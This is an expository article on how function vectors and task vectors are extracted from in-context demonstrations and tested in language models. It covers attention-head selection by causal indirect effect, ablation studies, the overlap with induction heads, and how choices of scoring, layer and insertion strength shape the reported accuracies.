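# How function vectors and task vectors from in-context demonstrations are tested

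## Task vectors, function vectors and what it means to test one

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "tall → short, wet → dry, early →", a capable model continues with "late", although the prompt never states that the task is to give opposites. Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and the last input, whose output the model must supply, is the query. A 10-shot prompt has ten demonstrations, while a zero-shot prompt has only the query. Given only "early →", a model cannot tell whether to give an opposite, a synonym or a French translation, and it mostly gets the answer wrong. *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) dates the modern study of in-context learning to GPT-3, the 2020 model that did well on many language benchmarks from examples alone.

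In 2023 two groups independently reported that a single vector can hold much of the trace that demonstrations leave inside a model. A researcher can take this vector from a run with demonstrations and insert it into a run without them, and the model then often does the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called their version a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, and Todd, Li and colleagues called theirs a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Researchers still disagree about what such vectors hold and how far their effect reaches, and much of the disagreement stems from how they extract and test the vectors.

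### The last token and the attention heads

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues used most, has 28 layers. At the last token of the prompt, layer $\ell$ does this:

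$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after the layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that processes only this token, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Only attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. The model computes its next word from the final hidden state of the last token, which in the antonym prompt is the arrow. Anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer must therefore reach the arrow through attention heads.

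The formula contains only additions, so the hidden state, also called the residual stream, is a running sum. A head's output has the same length as the hidden state, so one can sum the outputs of several heads and add the result to a hidden state. Summing across layers also assumes that nearby layers use roughly the same coordinates. Todd and colleagues base this assumption on an earlier finding that adjacent layers of a transformer can be swapped with little change.

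### Four ways to extract the vector

Hendel and colleagues run the model on some demonstrations and a query, and save the hidden state of the final arrow at one layer, $L$. This state is the task vector. By layer $L$ the arrow's state may already include information from the query, so the saved state could contain part of the answer. To avoid this, they use a dummy query when saving the state. For a fruit-to-colour task, they end the source prompt with "Plum", then run the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and overwrite the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the saved one. Later layers can still read the real query, because "Corn" keeps its own hidden state. As an alternative to the dummy query, they tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but this gave poor performance.

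Todd and colleagues first averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts for one task and added the average to a zero-shot run, which partly worked. To get a cleaner vector, they then scored every attention head by how much its output could restore the right answer in a prompt with scrambled examples. They kept the top 10 of 448 heads in GPT-J and the top 100 of 5,120 in the much larger Llama 2 70B. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over 100 10-shot prompts for the task and summed the averages. Averaging removes the details of particular queries, and keeping so few heads excludes most of the other information in the hidden state.

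Mean-difference vectors don't require choosing attention heads. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, averages the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with demonstrations and subtracts the average over 15 zero-shot prompts. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, run each of 256 queries with and without the task information and average the differences. In some of their runs, the task information is a written instruction instead of demonstrations. By construction, adding a mean-difference vector at full strength to the average zero-shot state yields exactly the average state with demonstrations. The vector therefore contains everything the demonstrations change, whether or not it is relevant to the task, presumably including the expectation that a one-word answer comes next.

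Some work from 2026 studies vectors computed from single prompts rather than averaged over many. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sums the outputs of the selected heads on one prompt, because an average over prompts would hide what each demonstration contributes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) computes a vector per prompt to compare prompts written in different formats, and averages only to steer the model. If the heads and prompts are the same, the mean of the per-prompt vectors is Todd and colleagues' function vector. A single-prompt vector is noisier and can carry traces of its own examples and query.

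| Vector | Formula | Prompts behind one vector | Usual insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | $\theta = h_L(S, x')$ | one, ending in a dummy query | replaces the hidden state |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | $v_t = \sum_{A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ | 100 | added |
| Mean-difference vector (Nadaf) | $d_\ell = \bar{h}^{\text{demo}}_\ell - \bar{h}^{\text{zero}}_\ell$ | 15 with demonstrations, 15 without | added, at strengths from 0.5 to 5 |
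| Per-prompt function vector (Wang and colleagues) | $v(p) = \sum_{A} a_{\ell j}(p)$ | one | added, at a range of strengths |

In the table, $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x'$ for the dummy query, $A$ for the set of selected heads, $t$ for the task and $p$ for a prompt. A bar marks an average over prompts.

### One name, several objects

Researchers use the terms "task vector" and "function vector" inconsistently. "Task vector" already meant a direction in a model's weight space when Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Nadaf calls the mean difference a function vector, while Horiba and colleagues call it a task vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses "function vector" for both of the 2023 constructions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*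 (2026) uses "task vector" for the average hidden state for a task after centring, which subtracts what the tasks have in common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) selects heads by how far they depart from their own average behaviour and injects only the departures. It also uses the term "function vector".

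The distinction matters because there is evidence that the constructions behave differently. In a graph-tracking task, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that a mean-difference vector was nearly at right angles to a task vector extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method. The two vectors came from different positions in the prompt, which may account for some of the difference. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both 2023 constructions on up to 36 models. Function vectors did better on average in models that had undergone post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), while task vectors did worse in those models.

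Yanaka and Yamamoto report a similar split. Task vectors beat function vectors on their hardest task, picking out the words that a negation governs, and also tended to do better at later layers. They suggest that the insertion method may be one cause, because replacing a hidden state erases what earlier layers computed there, while adding to it does not. If that is right, the advantage comes from replacing the hidden state and is little evidence about the vector. Their comparison changes both the vector and the insertion method, so it cannot separate their effects. A result for a mean-difference vector is therefore weak evidence about a function vector in Todd and colleagues' sense until someone runs the same test on both.

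### The tasks

Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 short tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They divided the full set into abstractive and extractive tasks. In abstractive tasks, such as country to capital, person to instrument and landmark to country, the answer is not in the prompt, so the model must produce it from what it learned in training. In extractive tasks, the model must pick the answer out of the prompt, for example the first item of a list, the one fruit among several animals, or the person named in a news sentence.

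Hendel and colleagues sorted their 18 tasks differently, into algorithmic, translation, linguistic and factual groups. The algorithmic group includes both extractive tasks, such as "first item of the list", and abstractive ones, such as "next letter of the alphabet". The abstractive tasks are the relevant ones for studying relations between words, although some, such as capitalising, concern spelling more than meaning.

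Nearly all the answers are short. Hendel and colleagues allow only single-token outputs. Todd and colleagues kept 2,398 antonym pairs in which both words are single tokens, and in other tasks they check only the first token of longer answers. Checking only the first token can be lenient. If a model's vocabulary splits "San José" after "San", then "San" alone counts as correct, even though "San Salvador" also starts with it. Nadaf's 12 tasks allow a few more tokens, and any output that contains the right string counts as correct.

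Most of what researchers know about these vectors comes from one-word puzzles that a person would solve at a glance. Yanaka and Yamamoto criticize earlier work for this, and they use a negation task to try to get beyond it. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) went further, using mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They concluded that fixed vectors work for simple mappings but fail when the answer requires several steps of reasoning over the input.

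### The parts of a test

Todd and colleagues' basic antonym test has all the parts that the others have. The source prompts are the 10-shot antonym prompts from which the vector comes. The recipient prompt is "Q: early", a line break, and "A:". At layer 9 of GPT-J the experimenter adds the vector to the hidden state of the last token and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The score is the share of queries for which the model's most probable next token is the right one, and the baseline is the same share with nothing added. Da Silva and colleagues write the insertion step in a form that covers both kinds:

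$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the vector joins the existing hidden state, with $\alpha = 0$ it replaces it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The choice of each part affects what a good score means, and the choice of recipient prompt matters most. "Q: early A:" gives no hint of the task, whereas every template in Nadaf's zero-shot prompts names it, as in "The opposite of early is". With such a template, the vector only has to strengthen what the prompt already specifies, and in Nadaf's results accuracy with the vector does correlate with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model).

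The choice of layer and strength can also subtly inflate a vector's measured accuracy. Todd and colleagues fix the layer at about a third of the model's depth for their main comparisons, a value they had found to work well. Hendel and colleagues pick it on separate development data. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over a sweep of layers and strengths, as do Wang and colleagues, and taking the best of many attempts is bound to overstate a method's accuracy somewhat. Da Silva and colleagues searched more widely, over every layer, eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, with 50 test pairs per task for function vectors. They call the resulting estimate optimistic. This makes their conclusion that the vectors often fail more convincing, though it would have weakened a claim of success.

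The papers also scale their scores differently, so the same percentage in two papers can't be compared directly. Todd and colleagues test only on queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so 100% means that the vector does as well as the demonstrations did. They report that dropping this filter hardly changes the results. Da Silva and colleagues divide by the model's 5-shot accuracy. Hendel and colleagues report raw accuracies alongside those of ordinary in-context learning.

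Comparison with a zero-shot run without the vector shows that the vector had an effect, but not that this particular vector was needed. Horiba and colleagues split their vectors along two directions chosen on theoretical grounds and tuned the size of each part, which raised accuracy. To test whether those particular directions mattered, they also tuned along random ones. This sometimes raised accuracy too, though less reliably, so only part of the gain supports the theory.

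### Causes, correlations and the question of geometry

If inserting the vector changes the model's answer, the vector can drive the behaviour. Training a classifier to read the task off the hidden state doesn't show this, because the classifier can succeed on information the model never uses. This is why Todd and colleagues looked for causal features rather than correlations.

Researchers often treat these tests as evidence about whether language models encode relations geometrically, meaning that a relation such as country to capital corresponds to some regular spatial structure among the model's internal vectors. That structure might be a linear map, or a constant offset that leads from France to Paris and equally from Japan to Tokyo. Opiełka and colleagues, who treat each task as a relation between entities, cite five earlier papers that take function vectors to encode the concept behind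 the task. Todd and colleagues argue that their function vectors trigger a computation in later layers and are not offsets between words, although a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" to "France" can look like one at first.

The test procedure gives some reason to be cautious about the simple reading. Todd and colleagues add the vector at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "A", rather than at the token for "France". A correct "Paris" therefore shows that the model can retrieve the capital once the state at the colon has changed in the right way, but not where the vectors for France and Paris lie relative to each other.

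## Scoring attention heads by their causal indirect effect

A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs, so its content depends on which heads are included. To choose them, Todd and colleagues scored heads using activation patching, in which they copied an internal value from one run of the model into another and measured how the output changed. Most later work on function vectors has reused their score, so any weakness in it affects that work too.

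### From prompts to a ranking

The experimenter first runs the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations of a task $t$, such as giving antonyms. Each prompt has its own demonstrations and query, and the experimenter records the output of every head at the last token. Averaging the outputs of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ over these prompts gives its mean output on the task, $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Todd and colleagues averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly.

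The experimenter then spoils the demonstrations. The shuffled-label prompt "tall → dry, wet → short, early →" contains the same words as a correct prompt, but the outputs no longer match the inputs, and the model is less likely to answer "late". The experimenter runs this prompt a second time, replacing the output of a single head at the last token with that head's mean from the correct prompts. Later layers process the altered hidden state as usual. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer:

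$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled-label prompt, $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the model's probability for the correct answer $y$ (or its first token), and $:=$ marks the replacement. If "late" has a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head's CIE on that prompt is 0.05. The name comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the parts that pass through different intermediate steps. Here the demonstrations are the cause and the head is the intermediate step.

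The average indirect effect (AIE) takes two averages. The first, $c_t$, is the head's mean CIE over the $n$ shuffled prompts of task $t$, and the second is the mean of $c_t$ over all $T$ tasks:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_i), \qquad \mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

To continue the invented example, suppose the same head has CIEs of 0.09, 0.03 and −0.01 on three more antonym prompts. Its mean CIE for the antonym task is then 0.04. If its mean for the country-to-capital task is 0.02, its AIE over the two tasks is 0.03. The experimenter repeats this for every head, ranks the heads by AIE and keeps the top few. Every task's function vector uses the same heads, so two function vectors from one model differ only in what those heads output.

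### Settings and scores

Todd and colleagues computed the means from 100 correct prompts per task and scored the heads on 25 shuffled 10-shot prompts per task. They used only abstractive tasks where the model, given ten demonstrations, did better than always guessing the most common answer. For GPT-J, 18 tasks qualified. Each head needs its own patched run on each shuffled prompt, so ranking GPT-J's 448 heads across these tasks takes about 200,000 runs.

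| Model | Heads in total | Heads kept | Share kept | Highest AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% | about 0.053 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% | about 0.047 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% | about 0.037 |

They chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy on zero-shot prompts stopped rising at around ten for most tasks, although some tasks kept improving with more. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applied the method to models that also take images, found that accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads and then fell, as less informative heads added noise.

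Opiełka and colleagues find that most heads have AIEs close to zero, with a long tail of higher scores. The high-scoring heads barely overlap with those they chose by similarity. In GPT-J, the top ten heads are mainly in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attend most strongly to the outputs of the demonstrations. The top heads are also fairly consistent across tasks.

There is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built control vectors from the heads with the lowest causal scores, and others from heads outside their selected sets. Accuracy fell to or below that of the model without a vector. Adler and colleagues report that suitable heads can also be found without the AIE. They rank heads by how far each departs from its average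 behaviour, which needs only a single forward pass and gives vectors that transfer about as well. Because this ranking involves no patching, a vector that works is weak evidence that the causal ranking was needed to build it.

### What a small effect implies about a sum

An AIE of 0.053 means that GPT-J's best head raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. A small group of heads could still have a large combined effect, because probabilities are a poor scale for adding up effects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that most patching effects add up in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

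Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 1%, and each of ten heads adds 0.5 to its logit. One head alone raises the probability to 1.6%, a CIE of 0.006. If the logit effects add, all ten together raise it to about 60%, but summing their CIEs would predict about 7%. If the model instead already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 despite the shuffled labels, no head can have a CIE above 0.1 on that prompt, and such prompts pull the average down.

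Heads with small individual effects may not have a large joint effect, because two heads may carry the same information and later layers may gain nothing from a second copy. Single-head scores can't distinguish this case from one in which the heads complement each other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared joint with separate patching in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching several neighbouring feed-forward layers together gave a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. This comparison didn't cover attention heads, and some of the excess may come from measuring the effects in probabilities.

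Inserting a function vector is also a different intervention from the one used to score heads. Scoring replaces one head's output at the layer where it arises, while insertion adds all the selected outputs at one layer, on top of what the heads already produce there. Todd and colleagues tested whether moving the outputs to a single layer matters by adding each head's mean output at its own layer instead. This worked about as well on average, though in zero-shot prompts it did worse on English to French and better on present to past tense. Whether the summed vector works can still only be tested by inserting it.

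### Removing the heads instead

Patching a correct value into a spoiled prompt tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Testing whether the head is necessary when the demonstrations are good requires ablation, which means removing the head's contribution while the model processes a correct prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran this test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which had been the leading explanation of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. For example, after "Dursley" has followed "Mr" once, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction the next time "Mr" appears. They identified induction heads by feeding the models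 random token sequences repeated twice and measuring how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They identified function-vector heads using Todd and colleagues' score with 100 prompts per task.

They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured 10-shot accuracy on 19 others, so the heads weren't tested on the tasks used to select them. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task data. This removes the head's contribution on a particular prompt but still gives the later layers an ordinary-looking input. Replacing the outputs with zeros or with those of random heads led to the same conclusions.

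Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suspected this was because some heads are both kinds, so they repeated each removal while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

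This is stronger evidence than the AIE alone that larger models rely on these heads when they do a task from examples. Across the 12 models, the damage from removing the heads showed a clear trend with model size, but function-vector scores did not. Llama 2 7B had very low scores. A model's highest AIE is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on its function-vector heads.

Earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they measured it as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale. This measure and few-shot task accuracy evidently capture different abilities, and function vectors concern the ability to do a task from a few examples.

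### The overlap with induction heads

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the function-vector score and the induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

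Todd and colleagues found what looks like a larger overlap in GPT-J, where three of the top ten heads also behave like induction heads. On repeated random tokens, these three placed 0.31 to 0.56 of their attention on the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. Several of the other seven attend to the demonstrations' outputs in the same way during a task but show no induction pattern on random tokens. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result, because Todd and colleagues counted heads with a relatively high induction score, a looser test than being in the top 2% on both scores, and GPT-J wasn't among Yin and Steinhardt's models.

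*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why removing induction heads can hurt performance. It divides the heads involved in in-context learning into those that help the model recognise the set of possible answers and those that help it pick the right one for the query. The top induction heads tended to rank fairly high among the recognition heads, so removing them also damages recognition.

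The correlation may originate in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

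Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that models learn induction first because it is simpler, and that some heads later switch to a more effective mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Alternatively, the heads that seem to switch may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is spread over more uses. In that case, removing heads with no induction role should have less effect, but it reduced accuracy a lot. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, which suggests that induction helps at least early in training. Suppressing induction heads during training, which Yin and Steinhardt propose as future work, would be a more direct test.

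### Heads that lower the correct answer

Heads that respond to the demonstrations don't all help. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters on two families of artificial rules. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B, and the model had to label a fifth pair. One rule assigned A when the digits summed to more than 7.

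Wang looked for heads whose direct contribution to the choice between A and B depended on the demonstrations' labels. This gave 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and rule family. Wang then tested each candidate by patching between prompts that had the same query but different rules, and called heads "writers" if they pushed towards the correct label and "cancellers" if they pushed away from it. The six combinations yielded 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads appearing in more than one.

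On 500 new prompts per combination, setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised the logit difference between the correct and the wrong label by 0.13 to 0.29 nats (units of natural logarithm). An increase of 0.29 nats multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 1.3. Accuracy rose in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the writers lowered the logit difference by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. In the smallest model, on one rule family, removing the writers lowered the difference by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed it very little, so a test that removed only the whole group would have missed both effects.

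This may not generalise far. The models could barely do the tasks, starting at 55% to 61% accuracy where chance is 50%. The labels "writer" and "canceller" also describe the average logit difference better than they describe accuracy. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their task averages instead of zeros, accuracy on one rule family rose in all three models, even though the average logit difference fell.

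Wang didn't select the heads by AIE, and notes that how far the two selections overlap is an open question. A head that consistently lowers the right answer would have a negative AIE, so it would rank at the bottom and be left out of the function vector. Heads whose roles change between tasks are harder to score. One group of cancellers in the 410-million-parameter model supported correct answers on antonyms, where removing it lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, but worked against them on country to capital. A head with large effects in both directions could have an AIE near zero when averaged over such tasks.

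The CIE is also poor at detecting harmful heads because it uses probabilities, which can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda demonstrated the problem in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right name less likely. Under one kind of corruption, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than that, and measuring probability missed one of the two heads. Under a stronger corruption, where that probability was 0.0005, it missed both. The logit difference detected both heads under both corruptions, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability.

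### What the score can miss

Scoring one head at a time misses heads that only work together. If later layers need the outputs of two heads, patching in either one alone changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. Ablation misses heads that can substitute for each other, because removing one changes nothing while the other still works. Some models also have backup heads, which become active only when another part fails. A backup head does little in correct prompts, so patching its mean output from those prompts into a shuffled prompt won't reveal what the head can do. Removing large groups of heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did, makes it less likely that a backup hides the effect, but doesn't show which heads depend on each other.

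The score also measures only what a head does at the last token. It misses the contribution of a head that links each input to its output earlier in the prompt, even though that contribution may be essential to working out the task. The score also underrates heads whose output depends mainly on the query, because averaging over 100 queries removes most of their contribution. The selection therefore favours heads that produce the same output whatever the query is. Such heads are suitable for building a reusable vector, but the top ten are only part of the mechanism behind in-context learning.

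Averaging over tasks hides heads that matter for only a few tasks. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.18 on one of the 18 tasks and does nothing on the others has an AIE of 0.01, about a fifth of the top head's. Todd and colleagues found that the leading heads are similar across tasks, which suggests that this isn't a serious problem for their task set. Where such heads are likely, one can rank the heads separately for each task, as *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* did for each visual relation. The vectors for different relations may then come from different heads, which makes them harder to compare.

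The way the prompt is corrupted is probably the most important choice, because a head can only get credit for restoring what the corruption removed. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to a name and swapping it for another name identified different sets of heads. Noise made one head look harmful that earlier work had found helpful, perhaps because it puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The results also depended on which word they corrupted. Corrupting the repeated name missed most of the three heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the other names found all three with almost every method.

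Shuffling the labels is a fairly mild corruption because it keeps the format and the set of possible answers. A head that conveys only that the answer is a capital city should therefore score low on the country-to-capital task, since the shuffled prompt already contains many capitals. In their work on negation, Yanaka and Yamamoto instead measured the effect on zero-shot prompts, where a head can also score well by supplying the format or the kind of answer. Their top heads in GPT-J run from the middle to the late layers, while Todd and colleagues' are in the early-middle layers. The corruption is only one possible reason for this difference, because the tasks also differ.

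When Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions, which have no labels to shuffle, they tried three replacements for the instruction: a random string of tokens, a passage of ordinary text, and an instruction for a different task. They roughly matched these for the probability the model assigned them. The top heads were broadly similar under all three, but those found with other tasks' instructions differed somewhat from the rest. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an instruction for the wrong task still signals that there is a task to do, so the comparison isolates information about which task it is. Random tokens and ordinary text lack that signal, so with them a head can score well just by indicating that there is a task.

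## Inducing a task in a prompt without examples

The most direct test of a task vector or function vector is to insert it into a zero-shot prompt, which has no demonstrations, and count how often the model answers correctly. Any rise in accuracy over the same prompt without the vector comes from the insertion. Both 2023 papers reported large rises. Later work with more models and other kinds of tasks found weaker effects, partly because the experimenters inserted the vectors and scored the answers differently.

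### Replacing the hidden state

Hendel and colleagues used the test to check a specific account of in-context learning. On this account, the model condenses the demonstrations into a vector without using the query, and then applies that vector to the query without looking back at the demonstrations:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T([S, x])$ is the model's output for demonstrations $S$ followed by query $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the condensing step, and $f$ is the step that applies the result. An ordinary run mixes the two steps, because at the final arrow every layer can attend to both the demonstrations and the query.

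The experiment separates inferring the task from applying it. The vector comes from a prompt that ends in the dummy query "Plum", so it can't contain "yellow", the answer for "Corn". It may contain a trace of "purple", the answer for "Plum", but that would tend to lower the score. The recipient prompt, "Corn →", has no demonstrations from which the model could infer the task.

Because the vector overwrites the arrow's hidden state, any other token would work equally well in the arrow's place. The later layers must get the task from the vector and the query from the hidden state of "Corn". That state may already contain many facts about corn, including its colour, but the model can't select the colour until it has the task.

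Hendel and colleagues tried this on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of in-context learning, while the zero-shot baseline reached 10% to 20%. For LLaMA 13B, their results average 15% without the vector, 79% with it and 87% with demonstrations. The averages cover very different cases:

| Model and task | Zero-shot | With task vector | With demonstrations |
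|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-J, upper to lower case | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |

LLaMA 30B nearly always gives the first item of a list even without the vector, so its 98% accuracy with the vector is almost no evidence of the vector's effect. On the next-letter task, GPT-J did better with the vector than with demonstrations, so in-context accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy with the vector. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for English to Spanish reached only about a third of the in-context accuracy.

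### Adding a function vector

Todd and colleagues add their vector to the last token's hidden state instead of overwriting it, at a layer about a third of the way up the model. Average accuracy on their six main tasks rose steeply in all three models in their main comparison. They also report results for 34 more tasks in two of these models.

| Model | Layer | Zero-shot, six tasks | With function vector, six tasks | With function vector, 34 further tasks |
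|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 74.2% |

Adding the plain average of the hidden state over 10-shot prompts, without selecting heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. This is the main evidence that selecting heads gives a better vector, but using layer 9 for the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Todd and colleagues chose that layer because function vectors work well there, and on antonyms the plain average reached 24.3% at layer 12.

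Results also vary widely by task here. In a separate set of runs on the same six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector ranged from 20% for the past tense to 83% for capitals. The function vector had little effect in GPT-J at any layer on four other tasks: giving a synonym, judging the sentiment of a review, naming an athlete's sport and putting a word's first letter in lower case.

With ten demonstrations, GPT-J beat always guessing the most common answer on all four tasks, so these failures don't show that it lacks the abilities. Scoring may explain part of the synonym failure, because the dataset keeps one answer per word and other valid synonyms count as wrong. It can't explain the failure on the lower-case task, which has exactly one right answer. GPT-J may handle that task in a way that a single vector captures badly, since Hendel and colleagues' method also did much worse at converting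 letters to lower case (46%) than to upper case (94%). Their other models show no consistent gap in that direction.

### What counts as a correct answer

Checking only the first token of an answer applies the same loose standard to runs with a vector, runs without one and runs with demonstrations, so it inflates raw accuracy more than it distorts the comparison.

The same vector can get three different scores, depending on how they are scaled. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 countries right with demonstrations. With the vector, it gets 60 of those 80 right, and 4 of the other 20. Todd and colleagues keep only the 80 that the model got right with demonstrations, so the vector would score 75%. Hendel and colleagues report raw accuracy, which would be 64%. Da Silva and colleagues divide raw accuracy by in-context accuracy, which would give 80%.

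The filter also excludes queries that the model answers correctly with the vector but incorrectly with the demonstrations, like the 4 in this example, though in practice the filter makes little difference for GPT-J.

A low zero-shot baseline can make a vector look more informative than it is. Given only "Q: early" and "A:", a model may continue with an explanation or a whole sentence, which counts as wrong even if the model could easily have produced the antonym. A vector that only made one-word answers more likely would then gain some accuracy without specifying the task. It couldn't raise GPT-J's accuracy on capitals to 83%, because a one-word answer could still be the currency, the language or many other things. But it could account for part of a smaller gain.

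### Choosing the layer and strength

With few test queries, reporting the best of many layers and strengths can inflate the result by a lot.

Suppose a vector gives the right answer half the time at every setting, and an experimenter tests it at ten layers and four strengths, with 20 queries for each of the 40 settings. Scores will vary by chance. If the results at different settings are independent, the best of the 40 scores will average about 74%, so an experimenter who reports that score will overstate the vector's accuracy. With 1,000 queries per setting, the best score would average only about 53%. Retesting the best setting on new queries would give 50% on average, however few queries there were.

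Real sweeps inflate accuracy less than this, because the settings usually share the same queries and neighbouring layers behave alike. But the sweeps are still large enough to be a concern. In a 32-layer model with enough heads, Da Silva and colleagues' search covers 2,048 settings, each with only 50 test pairs.

The same concern applies to the two 2026 papers that report the best result of a sweep. Nadaf tries every layer and at least eight strengths, on tasks with 60 to 95 word pairs each. Wang and colleagues try the first ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, with strengths from 1 to 25. They mostly use the score to compare vectors with one another. Every vector gets the same sweep, so the inflation should partly cancel out in these comparisons, but the absolute accuracies are still too high.

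Success at a large insertion strength is also weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Da Silva and colleagues try strengths up to 64 because a vector built from a few heads can be small compared with the hidden state. Strength 1 adds roughly what the selected heads produce during in-context learning, but strength 25 adds far more than they ever produce.

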